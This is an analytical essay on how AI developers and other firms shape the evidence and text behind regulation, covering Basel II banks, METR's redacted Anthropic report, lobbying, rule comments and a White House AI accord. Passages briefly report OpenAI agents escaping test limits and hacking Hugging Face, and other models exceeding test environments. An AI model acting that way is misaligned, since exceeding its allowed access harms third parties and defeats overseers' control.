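Banking offers better evidence than AI does on what companies do when the rules depend on their own measurements. A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. Riskier loans require more capital, and the bank knows more about its borrowers than the regulator does. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, banks could estimate how likely each borrower was to default using their own statistical models, once the supervisor had approved them. Other banks used standard risk weights, which set how much of a loan counts towards the capital requirement.

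*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) uses data on individual German loans to study the change. Banks adopted the models in stages, so the paper could compare loans under the two systems. It found that banks systematically underreported risk, and that the banks with the most to gain underreported it more.

An earlier version, a European Central Bank working paper, puts the shortfall at 0.5 to 1 percentage points of the default rate. For 10,000 loans, that means 50 to 100 more defaults than the bank predicted to its regulator. The 2014 version also reports that loans made under the banks' own models had higher default and loss rates than other loans, yet significantly lower risk weights.

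The shortfall was larger where it was more profitable, which honest mistakes would not explain, although the banks might have made some, particularly as the financial crisis arrived soon after the reform. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans their models rated as safer, which suggests they knew about the risk and priced it. Large banks gained at the expense of smaller ones, many of which could not justify building models. According to the researchers' brief for the Cato Institute, the banks' total credit risk rose, although the reform was meant to make them safer.

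In a 2025 review, Behn and colleagues recommend simpler rules, such as the leverage ratio, which requires capital in proportion to a bank's total lending and ignores the bank's risk estimates. They also report that banks had less discretion when there was more distance between them and their supervisors. The obvious objection to a leverage ratio is that it requires the same capital for a safe loan as for a risky one, and so rewards a bank for choosing the risky one.

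AI laws face a similar choice between thresholds based on training compute and thresholds based on dangerous capabilities. A compute threshold, such as the FRONTIER Act's 10^26 training operations, doesn't measure what a model can do, but it leaves the developer little to dispute. Dangerous capabilities are closer to what lawmakers care about, but the developer usually measures them.

The German study shows how large companies behaved when a regulator relied on their estimates and lower estimates saved them money. It covers one country and one industry, so it cannot show that AI developers bias their results. Bank regulators could eventually check banks' predictions against actual defaults, which happen every year, but nobody has a comparable record for checking a developer's estimate of catastrophic risk.

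### What Anthropic let METR publish

The nonprofit METR, which evaluates frontier models, has had more access to a developer's internal information than most outsiders get. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it.

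In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR reports that it could state its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR says it "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. The main public evidence is a benchmark index on which Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so a sceptic with only the public evidence could believe that very little had changed.

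Some redactions matter less. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato wrote on its behalf that the redactions, which included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, did not affect METR's conclusions.

Anthropic's stated reason was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is serious because, if AI research is speeding up as much as METR believes, helping every other developer catch up could make the whole field more dangerous, and nobody can take back a published research method. But the information is also worth a great deal of money to Anthropic, and a company that wanted to hide embarrassing evidence could give the same reason. The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when disclosure would be costly for a company, outsiders can no longer treat its silence as an admission, because they cannot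 tell whether it is protecting a secret or hiding a bad result.

To Anthropic's credit, it let METR publish the alarming conclusion, which a company that mainly wanted to reassure the public would have tried hardest to stop. It also let METR disclose that the redactions were important, so readers at least know that the redacted evidence exists.

The reason for the redactions fits some of the material better than the rest. Estimates of algorithmic progress might well show competitors where to put their effort. A forecast might spur competitors on, but it is harder to see how it would show them where to focus. Legislators need forecasts to judge how soon a law has to be in force.

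Anthropic's reason is also an argument against publication, but not obviously against telling a government in confidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic in November for the full version of METR's report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that a reason to keep secrets out of print does not justify keeping them from a parliamentary committee.

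Byrne has the stronger argument. Anthropic could have reduced the risk of a committee leak by offering a secure reading room or a closed briefing by METR's staff, but White offered neither. As things stand, Anthropic benefits from the secrecy and alone decides how much of it the public interest requires.

The strongest point in Anthropic's favour is that it did not have to give METR access at all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report, and urges Congress to subpoena the redacted material. But relying on a company's consent has drawbacks. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions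 could affect its future access to companies.

METR's access exposed a vague favourable message much like the one in the cheap-talk model. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

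The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not a lie, but a reader could as easily have taken it to mean 1.2 as 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks were low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR had already found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with too small a sample.

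### What governments can find out about unreleased models

The US government mostly has to ask developers for access to their models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that invites developers to share powerful new models with the government before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. The voluntary tests concentrate on hacking (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). Officials would therefore learn little about other dangers even if developers cooperated fully.

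The public knows even less than the regulator. In August, the White House announced that it had finished its AI testing framework but withheld the document, the metrics and the start date, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. It had still not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The large developers had read it by then, but the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The secrecy therefore kept the framework from the large developers' critics without preventing those developers from preparing for the tests.

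Federal agencies can compel answers when they investigate a company. In October the Federal Trade Commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives as part of a widening inquiry into AI safety, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). But agencies use this power to find out whether a company has broken existing law, and it is a slow way to learn what a new law should contain.

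California goes further than the federal government. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, which creates the kind of confidential channel Byrne asked for. A developer may redact the safety documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can later check whether the reason was honest. The law's weak point is that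 developers write the summaries themselves, and the state has no laboratory that could repeat the underlying tests.

The EU has the strongest formal powers. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model passes 10^25 training operations, or after it becomes clear that the model will. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and ask for access to the model, including its source code. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that refuse. But most of the Act's duties apply to models placed on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a developer keeps for its own research.

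Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute can test models themselves, but only if the developer agrees. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September 2026, which raised fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier AI. In a December letter, White describes the company's work with the institute as continuing, so the refusal did not end the relationship.

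That same month, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the government to ask what developers had to report after an incident like the one in July, when several OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. She also asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

A well-equipped institute can test how well a model hacks or whether it will help with a biological weapon, without taking the developer's word for it. But testing the model won't show whether the developer is already using a stronger one, or how fast its research is moving. METR learned about the acceleration at Anthropic from interviews, internal records and the scores of unreleased models. An institute that received only a finished model a few weeks before launch would have seen almost none of this evidence.

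## How companies supply evidence to lawmakers and agencies

A congressional office often has only a few days to work out what an AI bill would do, and the staffer who handles technology usually handles several other subjects too. A developer's lobbyist can offer a summary of each clause, an estimate of what compliance would cost, and answers to the objections other members are likely to raise. The staffer knows that the lobbyist has an interest in the bill, but the office works from the biased analysis because it is ready and nobody has written an independent one.

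### Help for lawmakers who already agree

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) presents a theory of lobbying as a subsidy of free research, drafting and strategy that lobbyists give to lawmakers who already share their aims. The subsidy includes policy analysis, political intelligence (such as counts of expected votes) and labour (such as writing a speech). Around 1960, one senator said that lobbyists could teach him in half an hour what would otherwise take him hours of reading.

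The theory explains why lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, a pattern researchers had observed since the 1960s. If lobbying worked by buying votes or changing minds, lobbyists would do better to visit undecided legislators. The evidence for vote-buying was also odd. One careful study found that farm groups had raised their contributions by only about $180 to win a vote on the 1985 farm bill, an amount that Hall and Deardorff note even people with little money could occasionally afford.

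In their account, a friendly legislator lacks time. Suppose two senators' offices each have 100 hours of staff time this month. The first senator cares a lot about AI and spends 50 hours on it, while the second spends 10. A developer does 20 hours of AI work for each office, which frees staff to do something else. If both offices keep to their usual priorities, total work on AI rises by 10 hours in the first office and by only 2 in the second.

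Lobbyists can do better than this because most of their help is useless unless the office contributes too. Only a member can introduce an amendment or bargain with colleagues over it. Hall and Deardorff therefore compare lobbying to a matching grant, where the donor pays in proportion to what the recipient spends. If the developer matches each office's hours on AI one for one, and the offices still divide their own time as before, work on AI rises by 50 hours in the first office and 10 in the second. The developer gets much more for its effort from the strong ally. It gets nothing from an opponent, who would not use the material or would use it against the developer.

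Hall and Deardorff's theory predicts that lobbyists will give the most help to their strongest allies, particularly committee leaders and other effective legislators, and will mostly leave opponents and the undecided alone. It also explains why legislators welcome think tanks and public interest groups that have no money or votes to offer. Hall and Deardorff designed the theory to fit patterns that were already known, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful new prediction would be. They also accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change minds.

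A developer can change a law without changing anyone's opinion by doing work that lawmakers lack the staff to do. A senator who already favours preemption but has no one to write the bill may never introduce it. If a developer's lawyers and analysts help, the same senator can have a bill, talking points and a list of likely votes within weeks.

This kind of lobbying involves less deception than one might expect. A company has little reason to mislead a legislator who shares its aims, and Hall and Deardorff note that a reputation for lying can ruin a lobbyist. But shared aims also remove the reason to look for mistakes. If a developer overestimates the cost of a rule that a senator already opposes, neither gains by checking the estimate. Someone outside the alliance has to check it, and may not see it until the committee votes.

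The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig raises a different objection, summarised by the journalist Matt Yglesias in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011). Legislators arrive in Washington caring about several issues, but lobbyists can offer help with only some of them. Over time the legislators drift towards those issues, although nobody has bribed them. Hall and Deardorff's model allows for this, since an office that accepts a matching grant may take staff off other work to earn more of it. A senator who cares about both AI exports and AI's effect on low-paid workers will probably find much more free help with exports.

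Subsidies also reach agencies through Congress. Legislators can press an agency to change a rule, but they rarely have the expertise or time to do so. Hall and Miler argue that lobbyists supply both to members who already object to the agency's actions. Such help may influence the agency more than the member's rank does. In *Why Comment?*, Kinnard (2026) examined which comments from members of Congress the Securities and Exchange Commission cited in its final rules, for rules proposed between 2010 and 2022. The commission was more responsive to better comments, but no more responsive to committee chairs or majority-party members than to other members.

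### How too much information can shut people out

An agency writing a rule may have the opposite problem of receiving far more analysis than it can use. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, traces information capture to this excess, which can take so many resources to handle that a company gains control over the rule.

Agencies have a reasonable legal duty to consider the comments they receive and respond to the significant ones. Levin (2025) reports that the Supreme Court has treated this duty as a procedural requirement in its own right for about a decade. But no law limits how long or technical a comment may be, so a company that might sue over the final rule has good reason to submit every argument and document that could help it in court. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research that found individuals tended to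 send many similar comments with little new information, while organised interests sent enormous comments that seemed designed for "packing the record" before a lawsuit.

Each page, letter, call or meeting that a company adds makes it harder for everyone else to take part. A consumer group with one engineer can answer a 20-page comment, but probably not a 600-page one followed by letters, calls and meetings. As such groups drop out, fewer people point out which of the 600 pages are irrelevant or wrong. The agency's staff then have to settle hundreds of small technical points with the only party still taking part.

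This does not require corrupt officials, and Wagner thinks it can happen even when officials are determined to resist and the company has no plan to overwhelm them. A legislative subsidy, by contrast, works only if the recipient wants the help. A company can also flood an agency with documents while withholding the one test result that matters. Wagner calls the underlying fault "filter failure", meaning that administrative law gives participants almost no reason to sort and shorten what they submit. One of Wagner's remedies is for courts to defer more readily to rules that drew vigorous comment from all sides.

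### What comments change

It is harder to establish whether any of this affects the rules. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied ten rules from each of four federal agencies, with about 42 comments per rule. They recorded whether commenters wanted more or less regulation and compared each proposed rule with the final one. Business interests sent 57% of the comments and public interest groups sent 6%. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but the researchers found no similar shift towards other commenters' wishes. Most of these rules attracted little public attention, so the result may not carry over to a prominent AI rule.

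Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, studied 90 rules on toxic air pollution that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued between 1994 and 2009. The agency's records list letters, calls and meetings from years before each rule was public, and law students coded these by date, type and sender. Before publishing a proposal, the EPA had an average of 178 contacts with interested parties, including 84 informal contacts with industry and another 86 with industry that came from the agency's formal requests for information. Public interest groups averaged 0.7 contacts of any kind per rule, so industry's informal contacts alone outnumbered theirs by about 120 to 1.

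The EPA had practical reasons for working closely with industry. One official told the legal scholar Cary Coglianese that the alternative was to consult textbooks and write ridiculous rules. But by the time the public could comment on the rule, industry had spent years discussing it with the agency.

The comment period was only somewhat more balanced. Industry sent 81% of the comments and took part in every rule, while public interest groups took part in fewer than half. On average, the EPA listed 22 significant issues that commenters had raised about a rule and made changes in response to 13 of them. Of the significant changes, 83% weakened the rule. Rules that drew more industry comments tended to have more weakening changes, with a correlation of 0.56. The EPA rejected more than half of the requests to strengthen a rule, but only about a third of the requests to weaken one.

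The counts of contacts and comments are more reliable than the measures of influence. The EPA rarely identified commenters in its summaries, so Wagner and colleagues assumed that requests to weaken a rule came from industry. They could not reliably distinguish large changes from small ones, and their student coders often disagreed on some measures. A weaker rule is also not always a worse one. The EPA may have dropped requirements that did no good, or proposed unusually strict rules because it expected to give ground. Wagner later compared rulemaking at the EPA, the workplace safety regulator and the communications regulator and found large differences between them, so an AI regulator may not follow the air-toxics pattern.

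More recent work suggests that comments change less than agencies' replies imply. Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) analysed 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When an agency cited a comment, it left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love thinks they do this to keep their own policy while building a record that will survive a lawsuit. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* analysed rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, but substantive requests succeeded significantly less often. Legal objections received long replies but rarely changed the policy.

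Love's result is good evidence against treating every citation as a victory for the commenter, but weaker evidence that companies lack influence. A company that helped shape the proposal in private would count an unchanged text as a success. The changes that accompanied one-third of citations may also include the ones that mattered most.

### Who supplies evidence on AI

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) were the first to count the evidence that commenters give the US government on AI, in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, published in November. They searched the Federal Register, where agencies publish official notices, for terms such as "frontier model" and found 208 dockets, the files in which an agency collects everything submitted on one proposal or request. They kept the 40 that were mainly about AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. These came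 from ten agencies and held 13,698 comments.

Tran and colleagues then removed attachments of less than two pages, near-identical comments from mass campaigns, and supporting documents such as appended reports, which left 2,664 comments. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract each cited source and the sentence that relied on it. In a test on comments the researchers had annotated by hand, about four in five of the citations the model extracted were correct, and it found between 81% and 90% of the citations they had marked. They sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, first using fixed rules, then another model with web search, and finally their own judgment for the hard cases.

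Longer comments tend to cite more, so the study's statistical model compared comments of equal length. It also accounted for organisations that comment repeatedly and for dockets that attract more citations than others. The table's last column applies the study's ratios to its estimate of about four citations for a business comment of typical length.

| Commenter | Citations relative to business, at equal length | Citations in a comment of typical length |
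|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |

Businesses also relied heavily on websites, citing 83% fewer research articles than websites. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, and civil society organisations at more than three times. Trade associations cited about as much research as businesses did, but more than three times as many legal sources. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which companies speak from experience and their associations make the legal case.

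About half of the business comments contained a self-citation, but businesses were not distinctive in this. The researchers had expected them to cite their own work more than others did, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health consultations. Just 38 organisations (13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations) produced 55% of all self-citations. When businesses cited their own research articles, 64% were preprints, which have not been peer reviewed, compared with 38% for universities. The business figure rests on only 117 citations, and preprints are normal in AI research, making up 42% of all the research articles that commenters cited.

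Businesses sent only 709 of the 2,664 comments, and universities and civil society groups supplied more research, so an agency that wanted evidence from outside industry had it on file. This weakens the claim that public comments alone let AI companies capture a regulator through information. If they did, businesses would be expected to supply most of the technical literature and other groups to stay silent. Tran and colleagues point out that the result is also awkward for companies that call for "evidence-based" AI policy.

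Counting citations, however, would miss most of the private knowledge that gives developers their advantage. When a developer tells an agency that a test takes six weeks, or that a safeguard failed in its own laboratory, it has no publication to cite. Comparing comments at equal length also ignores volume, which is central to Wagner's account. A company that overwhelmed an agency with a very long comment would look the same as one that sent a short comment with the same number of sources per page.

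Companies may also have had little reason to flood these dockets with material. Many were requests for information or proposals that have not led to a regulation, so there was often no final rule that companies could use the record to challenge in court. That could change once an agency writes binding rules for frontier models.

Tran and colleagues also describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", the political scientist Roger Pielke's term for experts who widen the range of options before a decision-maker. They contrast these groups with "issue advocates", who try to narrow that range. The data are not enough to support this description, because they do not include which policies a comment supported, and an advocacy group can cite twenty papers that all favor the same policy.

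### Evidence that never reaches the public file

Companies can also present evidence through lobbying, congressional testimony and the media, where Tran and colleagues note that industry has an enormous advantage. Much can happen before a comment period opens, as the air-toxics records show, and lobbying can continue after it closes. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office, reviews important rules before agencies issue them, and its staff meet with outside groups. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* summarises a study by Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee that matched these meetings with changes to rules. The study found that more lobbying was associated with more substantial changes, and that the process favoured business groups in important respects. The Center campaigns for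 stronger regulation, and the association may arise partly because groups lobby hardest on the rules most likely to change.

Agencies sometimes issue rules without a comment period. *Access Denied* (Minovi, 2025), a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, counted about 600 final rules from six science agencies in the first six months of the second Trump administration, 182 of them issued without notice and comment. The law allows exceptions, but *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026), from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, describes them as narrow. It adds that even if a court later finds that an agency skipped the comment period unlawfully, a regulated industry may already have benefited, for example from a postponed deadline. Without a comment period, a university loses its main way of putting research in front of officials, while a company with a lobbyist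 can still ask for a meeting.

### Evidence from groups that companies fund

A company can also pay for evidence that someone else presents. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Marianne Bertrand and colleagues combined records of charitable grants by large companies' foundations with comments on US federal rules from 2003 to 2016. They found that shortly after a company's foundation gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments also resembled the company's more closely than other nonprofits' comments did. When a company's recent grantees had commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule more closely resembled the company's own comments.

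Companies may choose nonprofits that already agree with them, and the grants may pay for comments the nonprofits would have wanted to write anyway, as Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying would predict. The timing of the comments suggests that the money has some effect, but it cannot show whether a grant changed a group's views or only enabled the group to express them.

A sincere nonprofit can still mislead an agency by leaving out who paid for its work. An agency that hears the same argument from a company and from an apparently independent nonprofit will reasonably give it more weight. But Krishna and Morgan's model of two experts showed that a second adviser helps only if its bias differs from the first one's. An official who doesn't know about the company's grant to the nonprofit may count one interest as two.

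For the AI comment counts, Tran and colleagues classified commenters by type of organisation and did not trace their funding. A think tank with a large grant from a developer would therefore count as civil society, and its citations would add to civil society's apparent lead over business.

AI companies fund people who produce evidence. In March 2025 OpenAI announced NextGenAI, a $50 million programme of research grants, computing power and model access for 15 institutions, including Harvard, MIT and Oxford. Later that year Anthropic launched its Economic Futures Program, which funds research on AI's economic effects and invites policy proposals. Grants of computing power can make researchers unusually dependent on a company, because a university that loses them may be unable to run its experiments.

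Both programmes are public, and neither is proof that a company dictated a result. Much of the funded work would be hard to do without them, and Anthropic would deserve criticism if it sold systems that might displace workers and funded no research on that displacement. The main concern is selection. A company that chooses which questions to fund can leave unwelcome ones unanswered, even if every published paper is honest.

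Ties to a company also matter in open letters. Many supporters of the 2024 "EU needs AI" letter had ties to Meta, so anyone who took it as the independent view of many European businesses would have overestimated how widely those businesses shared that view.

Late disclosure caused trouble for Epoch AI, a research institute whose work policymakers often use. Epoch released FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test for AI models, in November 2024, but did not reveal until the following month that OpenAI had paid for it. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for the test had not known about the funding. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said that the contract had barred Epoch from naming OpenAI until around the launch of the o3 model, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. The test was still a good one, but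 OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions, and anyone comparing its models' scores with a competitor's would have wanted to know that from the start.

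## When the company writes the text

An official who has good evidence still has to turn it into a rule. A company can do this work too, by sending wording that the official can paste into a bill, a pledge or a standard. Such text is the most complete form of legislative subsidy, and it gives the company more control than advice does.

### Why wording matters more than advice

Suppose a developer tells a legislator that the largest AI companies should have outside audits. Few people would object, but whoever writes the bill still has to decide which companies and models to audit and when to start. A revenue threshold will determine which companies need an audit, as with the FRONTIER Act's tiers. If the bill covers only models released to the public, a developer can use an unaudited model in its own research indefinitely. An early version of California's SB 53 required audits, but only from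 2030, a long delay given how fast AI changes.

The size of the fine for breaking a rule matters as much as the duty the rule imposes. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is about a millionth of the value of a company worth close to $1 trillion.

Whoever writes the first draft provisionally settles all of these points, and everyone else reacts to that draft. People readily object to a clause they dislike but are less likely to notice one that is missing.

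While lobbying European officials in 2022, OpenAI argued in a paper that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could put it to high-risk uses. The distinction mattered because the AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Billy Perrigo of *Time* obtained the paper and reported in 2023 that the text the European Parliament approved did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk and included several changes OpenAI had proposed. Other companies wanted the same thing, so OpenAI may not have been decisive.

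### Model bills in US states

The best evidence on company-written text comes from US states, where interest groups have circulated model bills for decades. A model bill is a finished draft that a legislator in any state can introduce with small changes. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) brings together companies and mostly conservative state legislators to agree on such drafts.

In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez compared the wording of ALEC's model bills with that of bills in state legislatures. He found that legislators relied on the models more when they lacked the time and staff to write their own bills. Conservative legislators and those friendlier to business also used them more. Hall and Deardorff's theory would predict this, since the drafts went to allies who were short of help. The finding is a correlation,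 however, and states with small legislative staffs differ from others in many ways.

Rob O'Dell and Nick Penzenstadler later led an investigation for *USA Today* and *The Arizona Republic*, with the Center for Public Integrity, to measure how common copying was. They used software to compare nearly a million state bills with known model bills. In 2019 they reported that over eight years legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from models, and that more than 2,100 of these had become law. One, the Asbestos Transparency Act, sounds like a consumer protection measure, but companies wrote it to make it harder for asbestos victims to recover money.

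The software detected shared wording, so it would have missed a bill that put a company's idea in new words. The count also includes model bills from liberal groups and others with no commercial interest. Some of the copied laws may be good, and copying is a normal way for sensible laws to spread. The investigation still shows that many legislators introduce text they didn't write, often without telling voters where it came from.

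In 2025 ALEC also adopted a model bill on AI, the "Right to Compute" act, which makes it harder for a state to restrict the use of computing power. It is based on a law Montana had passed that spring. A state law on frontier models can also serve as a model bill even if nobody intended it to, as happened when federal drafters borrowed from California.

### The White House accord

The clearest recent case of a company executive drafting AI policy produced a pledge rather than a law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang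 of Nvidia.

*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) traces Zuckerberg's idea for the accord to the previous week's state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, where Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft before the executives' lunch with Trump, and Huang gathered support among the guests. The accord therefore went from idea to signed text in about a week.

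This account comes from anonymous sources, but two news organisations reported it separately. Gold (2026) reported it first, in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*. Politico then confirmed it with five people familiar with the meeting, who called Zuckerberg the chief architect. Two of them said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico, so nobody outside the process knows which words came from whom.

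The text of the accord fits on a page. It says that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems.
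2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The clause on hacking addressed a recent problem, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

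The accord sets no deadlines or penalties. The company hires the auditor, and the auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the text also leaves "independent" undefined. A firm that helped design a developer's safety controls could then audit them, or accept a scope so narrow that it missed the main risks. Two developers could therefore both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may perform them, but anyone can confirm the omission by reading the accord.

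Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The people around him disagreed about how much it settled. David Sacks, who advises the president on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) interprets this as treating the job as done. Amodei called the accord only "a start". In Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Read the deal* (2026), he adds that the technology has "very real risks" and that how to address them is still under discussion.

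Zuckerberg also called it a start, and "an accord that the whole industry could come to". That aim probably explains much of the text. Amodei had called for AI development to slow down, while Zuckerberg had distanced Meta from such calls. A page that both could sign within days was unlikely to require much that either company would find burdensome. Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but Microsoft and Amazon still did not sign.

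In the accord's defence, the alternative may have been no text at all. Trump had promised earlier that day not to limit AI development, and Zuckerberg's draft got six companies to publicly accept outside audits. An executive who offers a modest pledge when the government is demanding nothing has not weakened any rule. But senators were negotiating that month over a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, and its opponents could cite a signed pledge as a reason not to pass it. No evidence has emerged that the accord slowed the bill, and without such a harm it does not meet the outcome test for capture.

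The administration has since filled in some of what the draft left out. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, adopted its charter on 15 October. That started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. At its first meeting, the task force commissioned a report on AI risks but discussed no new laws or rules.

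On 3 December the six companies agreed to a set of deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that by 31 December each will form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when the companies also "aim to" have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) describes that meeting as required, which is a stronger commitment. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

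With four weeks to choose an auditor, the companies need an answer to Desai's question about independence much sooner than they did in September.

### What companies asked for in California

Companies also try to shape bills that someone else has written, and these attempts leave a better record. Anthropic set a useful precedent in 2024 when it published a letter listing the changes it wanted to SB 1047, an earlier California bill on frontier models. The changes included removing a proposed state agency and the power to penalise a company before any harm had occurred. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, accepted several of them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but anyone could compare the letter with the amended text.

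Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August, asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. This would have let OpenAI satisfy state law through commitments it was making elsewhere. The final law lets state officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, but only in place of the state requirement that developers report serious incidents. The EU code doesn't count.

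The largest concession was on audits. A version of the bill from July 2025 would have required large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2030. A group of experts convened by Newsom had recommended outside checks of this kind a month earlier, but legislators removed the requirement in September. Technology companies had long opposed such audits as too burdensome, so their objections probably played a part. It is harder to say which companies' objections mattered, because California marks the changes in each amended version of a bill but doesn't name whoever suggested them.

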